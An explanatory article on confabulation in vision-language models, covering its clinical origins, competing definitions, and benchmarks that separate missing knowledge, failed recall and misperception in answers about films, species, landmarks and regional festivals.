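# Confabulation in vision-language models when an image requires cultural or specialised background knowledge

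## What does it mean for a model to confabulate about an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and responds in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents, identify plants and buildings, and explain pictures they don't understand themselves. Anyone can recognise a dog on a sofa, but some pictures make sense only to a viewer with the right background knowledge. The viewer may need to know which film a still comes from, which festival a costume is worn for, what pun on a name makes a cartoon funny, or what disease causes a shadow on a scan. When a VLM lacks that knowledge or fails to retrieve it, it often gives a plausible but false explanation in the same confident tone as a correct one. This kind of error is called confabulation, a term from clinical neuropsychology.

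### How a vision-language model produces an answer

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design as three connected parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, commonly one list for each small patch of the picture. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind text chatbots, handles the words. An alignment network connects the two by converting the encoder's output into a form the language model can process together with text. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text. They then train the joined system on pictures with captions, and finally on pictures with instructions and example answers.

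The system writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and the tokens already written, and the system picks one. Unless a developer adds a search tool, the system doesn't look anything up in a reference work. Its facts about the world come from what Li and colleagues call parametric knowledge, meaning whatever was learned in training and stored in the language model's numerical settings. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, a wrong title early in an answer affects every sentence after it.

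A correct answer about an image may require up to three steps. The model has to get the visible content right, such as four people, a table and a red coat. It may also need recognition, which means linking the image to the particular person, work, place, species or object shown. Finally, it may need factual recall, which means retrieving something it learned about that subject in training. "How many people are at the table?" requires only the first step, "Which film is this?" also requires recognition, and "Who directed this film?" requires all three.

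### Perception errors and the POPE test

A perception error is a false statement about what is visible in the image, such as a wrong object, colour, count or word. The classic example is object hallucination, in which a model mentions an object that is not in the image. Early tests looked for such objects in captions. One metric, CHAIR, measures the share of objects mentioned in the captions that are hallucinated. Li and colleagues found CHAIR unstable, as the rate for LLaVA, an open model, rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption".

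They therefore replaced captions with yes-or-no questions, in a test called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). A typical question is "Is there a chair in the image?" The team took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each, half about objects in the picture and half about absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. The last version, which they called adversarial, might ask about a chair when the picture shows a dining table but no chair.

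Three of the five models answered "yes" to almost every question. On the adversarial questions, LLaVA answered "yes" 99.1% of the time, so its accuracy was 50.8%, close to chance. InstructBLIP, the best of the five, fell from 88.7% accuracy with random absent objects to 74.4% with adversarial ones. The models tended to report objects that usually appear in the kind of scene shown. Captions from four of them fit this pattern, with roughly half of the hallucinated objects among the ten most common in MSCOCO.

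POPE is still in use. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) applies it to 1,500 images. Li and colleagues left counts, attributes and positions for later work. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) uses a companion test, MME-Hall, which covers object existence, counting, position and colour.

Anyone can answer a question of this kind by looking at the picture. POPE doesn't test what the objects mean or where the scene comes from, so a model could score perfectly and still name the wrong film. The 2023 figures hint at this gap. On images from A-OKVQA, a benchmark whose questions require outside knowledge, MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA on POPE by 72.5 to 66.6 but lost on A-OKVQA's own questions by 38.7 to 50.5. Li and colleagues suggest that training data may explain the reversal, because MiniGPT-4 was trained only on captions, while LLaVA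 was also trained on complex questions. Two old models are a small sample, but the result is consistent with a distinction between recognising what is in an image and having the background knowledge to interpret it.

### The clinical history of the word

"Confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, "story" (Bortolotti, 2017, *Stranger than Fiction*). The clinical concept began with the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff, who described patients who made false statements they believed were correct. Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011) report in *Confabulations (I)* that Korsakoff called these statements "pseudo-reminiscences" and that Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin later introduced the present name. The paper also quotes the psychologist Morris Moscovitch's term "honest lie", which is still in use.

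Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with memory impairments after frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Clinicians call the first false claim primary confabulation and the claim that defends it secondary confabulation. Henry fills the gaps in his memory with whatever seems plausible given what else he knows, and he does not intend to deceive anyone.

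Bortolotti also quotes a definition by the psychologists Max Coltheart and Martha Turner that applies well to machines. They define confabulation as answering a question when you don't know or can't access the answer, instead of saying "I don't know", and without intending to deceive. The answer doesn't have to be false under this definition, and Bortolotti prefers definitions that allow a confabulator to be right by luck.

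A memory gap alone does not explain confabulation. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues point out that patients with Korsakoff syndrome tend to stop confabulating even while their severe amnesia persists, and that healthy people do not usually make things up when their memory fails. Many researchers therefore suspect a second fault, in the brain functions that monitor and control responses. For a VLM, too, explaining why the knowledge is missing does not explain why the model answers anyway.

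### Two definitions in AI

The older word in AI is "hallucination". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues write that it originally referred to filling in ungrounded detail, sometimes on purpose, but has since come to cover a vast range of failures.

The term "confabulation" entered official US guidance in July 2024, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1). The profile lists confabulation among twelve risks and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. This broad definition also covers outputs that depart from the prompt or contradict the model's earlier statements, and it would include a confident miscount of the people in a photograph.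 NIST attributes the problem to next-token prediction, which approximates the statistical patterns of the training data and can produce false statements as well as true ones. It considers the problem especially relevant to tasks that call for context or expertise.

Farquhar and colleagues use the word much more narrowly, for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". Arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines which tokens the model randomly picks. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They exclude consistent errors learned from training data, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because they attribute these to different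 causes.

An advantage of the narrow definition is that researchers can measure it. They ask the same question several times, group the answers that share a meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. Suppose they ask a model ten times which film a still comes from. H is log 2, or about 0.69, if five answers give one title and five give another, and zero if all ten give the same title. Across 30 combinations of text-only models and tasks, this score separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

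A model can name the same wrong film ten times, and a stable invention is at least as harmful to someone trying to understand a picture as one that changes with each attempt. From here on, "confabulation" therefore means a plausible false statement, given as fact, that fills a gap where the needed knowledge was missing or not retrieved. This definition is narrower than NIST's because it excludes perception errors, and wider than Farquhar and colleagues' because the false answer need not vary. Unlike Bortolotti's preferred definitions, it also requires the statement to be false, so a lucky guess does not count.

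### Confabulation or hallucination?

The argument over the two words predates both 2024 publications. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, used "hallucination" to show how changing a metaphor can change how people understand language models. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, whereas a confabulation is a false account that stands in for a missing memory. An invented film plot resembles a confabulation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, likewise argues that clinicians will better recognise these errors as confabulations. Its example is a treatment plan that GPT-3.5 produced for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis. The plan was detailed and orderly but recommended starting antiretroviral therapy immediately, which a randomised trial had shown to increase mortality.

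Another reason to use "confabulation" for images is that "hallucination" already has a settled technical use in that field, where it refers mostly to perception errors. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, equates higher accuracy on POPE with fewer hallucinations. Using a second term distinguishes invented background knowledge from invented objects.

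"Hallucination", however, is the word the public knows. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* notes that Cambridge Dictionary made it word of the year. "Confabulation" is also open to the charge of treating software as a person. NIST records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, yet its own preferred term, "confabulation", comes from the study of brain-damaged patients. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* calls the flaws of language models "functionally analogous" to the human condition, but places human confabulation within a conscious system. The analogy is sound for the pattern of behaviour, in which a gap is filled with something plausible, but it doesn't justify crediting a VLM with Henry's sincerity. The competing definitions also create a practical problem, because a figure for "confabulations"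 under NIST's definition would count different things from one under the definition used by Farquhar and colleagues.

### A constructed example: the film still

In this constructed example, a user shows a VLM a still from a film they have never seen and asks which film it is and what is happening. The film is a comedy that almost everyone in one country can quote but hardly anyone abroad has seen. The still shows four people at a courtyard table under a string of paper lanterns, one of them standing with a raised glass. In the film, he is toasting a wedding, and everyone else at the table knows that the bride has already called it off.

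An answer that names the right film and explains the joke, but puts three people at the table, contains a perception error. Another answer might describe the four people, the courtyard, the lanterns and the glass correctly, but attribute the still to a better-known family drama from the same country and explain that the man is announcing the sale of the farm on the night before his brother leaves for the city. The drama contains no such scene. This second answer is a confabulation, but a reader cannot tell from it whether recognition or recall failed, and researchers need separate tests to find out.

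The user can catch the miscount by counting heads, but can catch the wrong film only by knowing one of the two films, and a person who knew the comedy would not have asked. Everything the user can check in the wrong-film answer is correct, which makes the rest more believable. The invented plot also fits the picture, because the model produced it with the picture as input. For example, a raised glass suggests an announcement, and a shared table suggests a family.

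Clinicians face the same difficulty. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) reviews studies in which bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of confabulations. The rest were plausible, and only a listener who knew the patient's life could identify them. One patient, while waiting for his own brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital to accompany a friend. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

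Checking the answer against the image does not help either, and may even give the wrong one a higher score. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had to judge a VLM's answers without seeing the picture, as blind users must. One of the scores it introduced, Visual Fidelity, is the share of an explanation's visual details that a second model confirms in the image. Participants who saw this score multiplied by another, which measures how well the explanation rules out other answers, were 11.1 percentage points more accurate at judging correctness. The film viewer has the opposite problem, with access to the picture but not the background knowledge. Suppose that both answers about the still mention the number of people, the courtyard, the lanterns and the glass. The miscounting answer gets three of the four details right, for a Visual Fidelity of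 0.75, while the wrong-film answer gets all four right and scores 1.

Further questions may only lead the model to invent more. If the user asks why there are lanterns in the courtyard, the model can add a village feast to its story about the sale of the farm, much as Henry added an adoption to his story about being married for four months.

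## How can missing knowledge be told apart from misperception?

Several things could explain the wrong answer about the film still. The model may not have linked the picture to the comedy. It may have made the link without knowing the plot, or it may have learned the plot in training and failed to retrieve it. A still too dark to make out could produce the same answer. To find out which, researchers ask the model further questions about the same image, changing one thing each time.

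### The same question with the name supplied

"Who is the spouse of the subject in this image?" is a two-hop question. The model must first recognise the subject and then recall a fact about them. If the image shows Robin Williams, "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" requires the same fact but no recognition. A model that answers only the named version correctly has learned the fact, so its error on the image version has another cause.

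*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduces PopVQA, a dataset built for this comparison, with 15,395 pictures of well-known people, landmarks, paintings and logos. The team asked each model to name the subject of each picture and kept only the entities it named correctly. On these, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 45.3% of the factual questions when given the name and 27.6% when given the picture. Qwen2-VL had a much smaller gap, 47.6% against 43.3%. Because of this filter, failed recognition cannot explain the gap. Cohen and colleagues suspect that recognition finishes too late in the model's processing for it to recall the facts. For some entities the picture helped, as when a French national team shirt indicated the language its wearer speaks.

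Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, turned the same comparison into a score. They wrote 500 questions about images, each with a text-only twin, and measured relative degradation:

RD = (text score − image score) / text score

A model that correctly answers 80% of the text questions and 60% of the image questions has an RD of 0.25, so it loses a quarter of its accuracy when it has to recognise what the image shows. *See the World, Discover Knowledge* (2025), a Chinese benchmark of 1,100 images, instead pairs a question about what the image shows with one that also requires a fact about it.

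A developer can use an average of this kind to decide whether to work on a model's vision or its knowledge. But the right remedy for a particular wrong answer depends on what caused it, which the average doesn't show.

### The attribution tree

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, run a series of checks on each image-question pair and assign it one of five labels. They call the scheme an attribution tree because the result of each check determines the next one.

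The first step tests recognition. The model gets four yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the plant in the image [plant name]?", one with the true name and three with distractors, which are names of other entities of the same type. It passes only if it says yes to the true name and no to all three distractors. A model that guessed at random would pass one time in sixteen. One that always said yes would never pass, which matters because many models in the POPE study said yes to nearly everything.

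A model that fails this check gets the label "unknown entity". In the paper's example, the picture shows Mukden Palace, in the Chinese city of Shenyang. The model answers "In Beijing" when asked which country the complex is in, and when asked whether the complex is Mukden Palace, it answers no and identifies it as the Forbidden City.

Recognition can also fail because the image is poor. PopVQA and the other source dataset contain mostly clear pictures, so Vo and colleagues degraded images that the model had recognised. They did this in up to four steps, each with more blur and noise, heavier compression and lower resolution. After each step, they asked the model about the true name again. They labelled the first version that the model no longer recognised a "visual-evidence failure".

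If the model recognises the entity in the clear image, the researchers ask it the original factual question. A correct answer counts as a success. If the answer is wrong, they keep the image in view and ask again with the entity named, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" If the model now answers correctly, they label the error "unrecallable fact", because the model had the fact but could not recall it from the image. If it fails again, they label the error "unknown fact".

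The paper's other example needs this last check. Shown a picture of a Pale Tussock moth, the model says that the insect is native to the East Coast of North America. It then confirms that the moth is a Pale Tussock. That species is native to Europe and Asia, so the model recognised the moth but got its native range wrong. Asking the model where the Pale Tussock moth is native would show whether it lacks the fact or failed to recall it.

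A confident wrong answer is a confabulation if the model lacks knowledge of the entity or the fact, or cannot recall the fact. In a visual-evidence failure, the model has the knowledge to recognise the entity but no longer gets enough visual detail from the image to do so.

### What four models got wrong

Vo and colleagues tested four open models: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Their questions came from PopVQA and from the iNaturalist part of Encyclopedic VQA, which covers plant and animal species. They dropped yes-or-no questions and questions that offered a choice with "or". They also removed any question that at least one of the four models could answer when the image was replaced with a blank white canvas. This left 4,863 pairs from PopVQA and 2,116 from iNaturalist.

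The table shows the range across the four models. It omits visual-evidence failures because the researchers chose how many to create.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Success, best model | 34.9% (Gemma) | 20.8% (Llama) |

Unknown facts are usually the largest group. On iNaturalist they make up more than half of all cases for every model. The models could often confirm a species' name but had little information about where it lives or what it eats.

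The ranges in the table imply that, when a model recognised the entity but answered wrongly, naming the entity fixed 28% to 36% of the errors on PopVQA and 17% to 30% on iNaturalist. The gap that Cohen and colleagues measured is therefore real, but it accounts for fewer of these models' errors than missing knowledge does.

### How far to trust the labels

The success rates are lower than a user of these models would see, because the white-canvas filter removed questions that a model could get right by guessing and left a set that is harder than average. The filter suits the purpose of the study, since a lucky guess is not evidence of recognition. Together with the wording filter, it cut the PopVQA sample by 23% and the iNaturalist sample by 52%.

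The order of the checks lowers the success rates further. A model that fails the recognition check is labelled "unknown entity" even if it answers the factual question correctly. Mukden Palace and the Forbidden City are both in China, so a model that confused them could still name the correct country. The label also hides any problem that later checks would find, because a model that doesn't recognise a palace may also know nothing about it.

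A more serious weakness is that the recognition check supplies the name. Many people who could not name a film from a still would say yes if someone suggested the right title. Vo and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because open answers can contain aliases, partial names or broader categories, which made them hard to grade. Cohen and colleagues asked for names, and LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly named 925 of the 15,395 PopVQA entities, or 6%. Qwen2-VL named 3,143, or 20%. In Vo and colleagues' later study, the models passed the recognition check on 77% to 91% of the PopVQA questions. The figures are not directly comparable because the models and samples differ, but a difference this large suggests that confirming a name is much easier than producing one.

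The distractors may also be too easy. For iNaturalist, Vo and colleagues drew them from the same broad biological group, so an insect's distractors would be other insects. If the alternatives to "Pale Tussock moth" were a beetle, a grasshopper and an ant, a model could pass just by recognising a moth. The researchers acknowledge that a model may pass the check without identifying the entity precisely enough to answer a factual question.

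This mostly affects the label "unrecallable fact". Suppose a model can confirm the name of a moth but could never have come up with it. It gets the picture question wrong and the named question right, so the tree records a failure of recall when the failure was in recognition. The label "unknown fact" is safer in this respect, because the model failed even when it was given the name.

For unknown facts, the problem is instead in the grading. Where exact matching was not enough, a small text-only model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared the answer with the reference. One iNaturalist question is about the height range of the sweet cherry tree, and the reference answer is "15-32 metres". An answer of "up to 30 metres" would be roughly right but could still be marked wrong. Some of the iNaturalist errors counted as missing knowledge may therefore be imprecise answers.

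The tree gives no estimate of how often bad images cause errors, because the researchers made the degraded images themselves and kept only as many as there were unknown entities. Blur and compression also differ from the problems in users' own photographs, such as an odd angle, a hand in front of the object or a badly cropped frame. Damaged documents are another case, in which knowledge about the world would not supply the missing content. In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues collected 2,671 pairs of original and damaged document images to study models that report content as if they had read it when the visual evidence is missing or damaged.

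Finally, all four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A larger model will usually know more facts and recognise more entities, so the shares should not be taken to describe the leading commercial systems, although the method carries over to other models better than the shares do.

### Predicting the failure before the answer

The tree works only for someone who already has the right name and the right answer, and the person with the film still has neither. Vo and colleagues therefore tested whether they could predict the likely failure from the model's internal state. They trained a separate probe for each of the tree's four decisions. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a model as input. The probes were trained on each VLM's state after it had processed the image and question but before it had written any of its answer.

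They compared the probes with standard measures of uncertainty calculated from a model's answers, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words and semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect arbitrary answers. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four models. A higher score means that a classifier finds more of the target cases with fewer false alarms. The score for random guessing differs from row to row, so each result has to be compared with the random-guessing score in its own row.

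| Decision | Best probe | Best uncertainty measure | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model recognise the entity? | 86.7 | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| Was the image too poor, or the entity unknown? | 97.0 | 34.0 | 31.4 |
| After recognition, will the answer be right? | 62.7 | 31.4 | 29.6 |
| Is the fact unknown, or only unrecallable? | 53.5 | 52.4 | 49.8 |

Once a model has recognised the entity, its uncertainty is almost no help in predicting whether its answer is right. The best uncertainty measure scored 31.4, against 29.6 for guessing, even though the researchers picked the best one for each model after seeing the results. Someone who checks whether the model sounds unsure, or calculates its uncertainty, would therefore miss most of these errors. A probe of the model's internal state at the last eight tokens of the prompt was more useful, scoring 62.7, which is well above chance but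 far from reliable.

The 97.0 for poor images is less impressive than it looks. One group contained only artificially degraded images, and the other contained clear pictures of entities the model didn't recognise. A probe could separate the groups by detecting blur and noise, without any information about whether the model knew the entity.

None of the methods could reliably separate facts the model didn't know from facts it knew but couldn't recall. The best probe scored 53.5, less than four points above guessing, and Vo and colleagues describe the signal as weak. Training a probe on one subject was also of limited help in predicting errors on another. When the researchers trained the probes on PopVQA, which includes famous paintings, and tested them on iNaturalist, which includes moths, the score for separating unknown from unrecallable facts fell to 50.8. The score for predicting answer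 success fell to 51.9, while the two image-related probes transferred better, at 74.7 and 84.9.

Four separate probes, one for each decision, averaged 49.2 when combined, while a single classifier that chose among all five labels at once averaged 41.2. The useful information is in different places, with recognition clearest at the image tokens and answer success clearest at the end of the prompt.

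### Matching the repair to the failure

The probes were accurate enough for an experiment with repairs. Vo and colleagues let them pick the most likely label for each question and then applied a matching remedy, with GPT-5 as the helper:

- For a visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 generated a clearer version of the image.
- For an unknown entity, GPT-5 looked at the image, named the entity and described it in a sentence or two.
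- For an unrecallable fact, the VLM named the entity itself, and GPT-5 only wrote that name into the question.
- For an unknown fact, the VLM again named the entity, and GPT-5 supplied one to three relevant facts.

The VLM then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 21.9–31.5% to 55.1–64.3% on PopVQA and from 4.8–12.1% to 39.6–46.6% on iNaturalist. The gains ranged from 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points.

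Much of this improvement comes from GPT-5's knowledge. In most of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the largest part of the gain came from questions labelled "unknown fact", for which GPT-5 was asked for evidence for the answer. The experiment compares routed help only with no help. It doesn't test giving every question the same help, such as GPT-5's name for the entity plus a few facts, so it doesn't show how much the routing itself contributed. The remedy for unrecallable facts provides better evidence for the diagnosis, because it improved the results without adding any facts.

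The remedy for unknown facts can also fail in a way that is hard to notice. GPT-5 never sees the image at that stage and relies on the name that the VLM gives it. If the VLM mistook Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City and the probe wrongly judged that it had recognised the building, GPT-5 would return accurate facts about the wrong palace, and the final answer would be a confabulation supported by those facts.

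### When expectation overrides sight

The wrong answers discussed so far resulted from too little knowledge or a poor image. Prior knowledge can also cause a model to give a wrong answer about a clear image. If a model reports five fingers in a photograph of a six-fingered hand, it makes a perception error that stems from the knowledge that hands have five fingers.

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this commonsense-driven hallucination and tests for it with 300 pairs of generated images. Each pair has one normal picture and one that breaks a single expectation. A third of the pairs change a number, such as the fingers on a hand, a third change a relation, such as mice hunting cats, and the rest change a property, such as a blue banana. The model sees one image at a time and answers a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question about it.

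In the multiple-choice version, the eight models Chen and colleagues tested were on average 25.2 points less accurate on the altered images than on the normal ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 94.7% to 58.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell only from 89.0% to 81.7%. To find out whether expectation caused the errors, the researchers counted how many wrong answers on altered images would have been right for the normal image. Each question had three wrong options, so if the errors were random, about a third would match the normal image's answer. The actual share was between 58% and 86%, depending on the model.

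In one case, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, a small model that writes out its reasoning, was asked what was unusual about a pair of hands, one of which had six fingers. It counted by listing "thumb, index, middle, ring, pinky", the fingers a hand normally has, and got the answer wrong.

The yes-or-no results are harder to interpret. A typical question is "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" In the examples printed in the paper, the right answer is yes for the normal image and no for the altered one, so a model that tends to say yes would seem to be following common sense. The "2 and not 6" wording may also confuse models on normal images. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly better on altered images than on normal ones in this format.

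Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, criticise CDH-Bench for including ambiguous images and too few counting pairs. Their test has 554 hand-checked pairs of normal and altered images, and every question is about how many of some part a subject has, such as the ears on a rabbit. They kept most counts small so that difficulty with counting would not explain the errors. People scored 98.9% on the normal images and 97.5% on the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5% respectively, and in 77% of their errors on altered images they gave the normal count. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones.

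It is less certain whether the models detected the extra ear but ignored it. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the visual evidence is partly available inside the models but underused. Accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points when they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, by 4.3 points when they warned the models that some images were edited, and by 3.3 points when they increased the models' attention to the relevant parts. These gains support the argument, but they are small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and altered images. Most of the errors remained after each change, and in those cases the model may never have detected the extra part.

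Supplying the name of what an image shows can help distinguish missing knowledge from misperception. In the attribution tree, naming the entity corrects some errors, which shows that in those cases the model knew the fact but failed to retrieve it. With altered images, the name can make matters worse. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that could identify and count the parts of familiar subjects perfectly in normal pictures. On altered versions, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and writing the subject's name on the image lowered it by a further 2 to 6 points. A name in the question has a weaker effect. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results hardly changed, which suggests that seeing the parrot was enough to trigger the expected count.

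More background knowledge would help a model that places the Pale Tussock moth in North America, but not one that reports five fingers on a six-fingered hand. The second model already has the relevant knowledge about hands and needs to perceive the image more accurately.

### A different set of categories

Other researchers divide the errors differently. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, use four categories for mistakes in a model's written reasoning about an image:

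- A visual perception error is a misreading of the image, such as a wrong label, colour or position.
- A knowledge deployment error is the use of a wrong fact or formula from outside the image.
- A question comprehension error is an answer to something other than what was asked.
- A reasoning error is a faulty calculation or inference.

The two schemes agree about the moth. The model recognised it but gave a wrong fact, which Shi and colleagues would class as a knowledge deployment error. The schemes disagree about Mukden Palace, because MMErroR classes misidentifying an object as a perception error, whereas the attribution tree records an unknown entity. The difference matters for confabulation because someone can see a palace clearly and still not know which palace it is. A study that used the MMErroR categories would therefore count many failures of cultural recognition as perception errors.

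MMErroR also cannot separate a fact the model never learned from one it failed to retrieve. The attribution tree, by contrast, has no category for a misunderstood question or a faulty inference. If a model recognises an actor and retrieves the correct year of birth but miscalculates the age, the tree will probably record the error as an unknown fact. The model that answered "In Beijing" when asked for a country may have misunderstood the question as well as misidentified the palace.

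The benchmark tests whether models can diagnose errors. GPT-5 generated chains of reasoning with exactly one mistake in each, and twelve models had to classify the mistake by category. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 66.65%, compared with 23.45% for guessing and 76.22% and 89.52% for two groups of human experts. Because the researchers planted the mistakes, the share of each category in the benchmark doesn't show how common that kind of error is in practice.

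Knowing the type of error helped models correct an answer. In a test on 200 examples, Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 82.5% when it was shown the flawed reasoning, 84.0% when it was also told which step was wrong, and 90.5% when it was told the type of error instead. GPT-5.2 reached 80.5%, 82.0% and 89.5%. LLaMA-4-Maverick, the weakest of the five models, gained only 2.5 points from knowing the type. These results give some independent support for matching the remedy to the failure, although the models were given the correct diagnosis and did not have to work it out.

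Clean categories also required a lot of selection. Shi and colleagues kept 1,997 of 10,000 flawed chains. They discarded some because the single mistake could plausibly belong to more than one category, even though GPT-5 had been told to plant a specific kind of mistake.

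## What do models invent about regional works, foods, festivals and places?

The model that mistook Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City named a more famous building of the same kind. Researchers have found many such errors in tests on regional foods, festivals, clothes and works of art. Other wrong answers are vague rather than false, and some are detailed explanations based on a wrong name. A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong can't distinguish these cases, so studies in which researchers also read the models' explanations are especially useful.

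### Three ways to get a festival wrong

In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 77 pictures of fire and asked for the name and general category of the cultural event or tradition in each. Thirty pictures showed Western festivals such as Burning Man in the United States, 37 showed traditions from China, Iran and Peru, and ten showed emergencies such as wildfires. Two evaluators then judged whether the answers drew on specific cultural knowledge or only on generic features such as flames and crowds.

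Models sometimes confabulate by naming something similar but better known. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, tended to answer Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man when it did not recognise a festival.

Other answers give only a vague label. Qwen2.5-VL-72B called a picture of Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China, a "Bonfire festival". This is unhelpful but not false, so it is not a confabulation. It is not an abstention either, because the answer doesn't indicate that the model failed to identify the festival. *Rice-VL* (2025) similarly reports that general-purpose models often fell back on generic object detection when they had to locate Southeast Asian cultural items in images.

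In the most misleading answers, the model builds a story around a wrong identification. One of the Qwen models identified an image of a wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night. Its explanation was that the fire resembled the bonfires people in the UK light that night, and that the event appeared to be a public gathering. The bonfire tradition is real, which makes the explanation more believable, but it has nothing to do with the image. Such a story usually contains several confabulations that all depend on the wrong name, and it can also lead to perception errors, such as reporting a crowd that isn't there.

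The prompt partly caused the error in the wildfire case. Yu and colleagues deliberately asked for a tradition when there was none, as a stress test. Even so, each model recognised between 70% and 100% of the emergencies.

The study is better evidence that these patterns exist than of how often they occur, because it is small and its tables conflict. One table attributes the Guy Fawkes answer to the 72B Qwen model and another to the 7B version. In one example GPT-4o recognises Huobajie, but the accuracy tables give all nine models 0% on that festival. Yu and colleagues blame Western-centred training data for the gaps, but their results suggest that fame matters at least as much as region. No model named Samhuinn, a Celtic festival in Scotland, in more than 10% of the festival's pictures, while GPT-4o named Peru's Inti Raymi in 43%.

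### Naming the country and naming the thing

A model can often tell which country something comes from but not what it is. *IndiaCultureVL-Bench* scores the two answers separately, using 100 generated images of Indian foods, festivals, textiles, instruments, dances and monuments. Four small open models named the country correctly in 84% to 99.9% of cases on average, but the item in only 45% to 84%. They did badly on instruments such as the veena and tabla, the dance form kathak, and even butter chicken.

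The country scores are less impressive than they seem because every image in the benchmark is Indian. A model that answered "India" for any picture that looked vaguely South Asian would score close to 100%.

Irrelevant text in the prompt could also change the answers. Adding the name Yuki at the end cut InternVL3-1B's country accuracy from 93% to 9%. According to a control experiment, most of that drop came from the signature format and a smaller part from the name being non-Indian. A prompt with a persona from a non-Indian diaspora led another model, LFM 2.5 VL, to relabel Indian items as Japanese ones, such as tempura, a kimono and sakura mochi.

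Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, in *GIMMICK*, found a similar gap on much broader material. They tested 20 VLMs and 11 text-only models on 728 traditions from 144 countries, taken from UNESCO's records of intangible cultural heritage. The larger models averaged around 90% when picking a tradition's country from four in the same part of the world. On open questions about an image of a tradition, the best VLM, GPT-4o, scored 25.44%. The closed commercial models answered 30% of the questions about food correctly, but only 10% of those about festivals and 8% about rituals.

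The 90% and 25% figures are not directly comparable. In the country task, models could also receive the tradition's name, and they performed poorly with images alone. The open answers had to begin with the exact reference answer, so an unusual spelling counted as an error. When Schneider and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers instead, the scores rose, but the regional differences remained.

Telling the models which country the image came from raised accuracy on the open questions by about half for most regions, and nearly doubled it for sub-Saharan Africa in two of the larger open models. So the models had some of the knowledge but had difficulty retrieving it from the picture, although a country name also makes guessing easier. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes cultural concepts a model knows nothing about from those it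 fails to access through an image.

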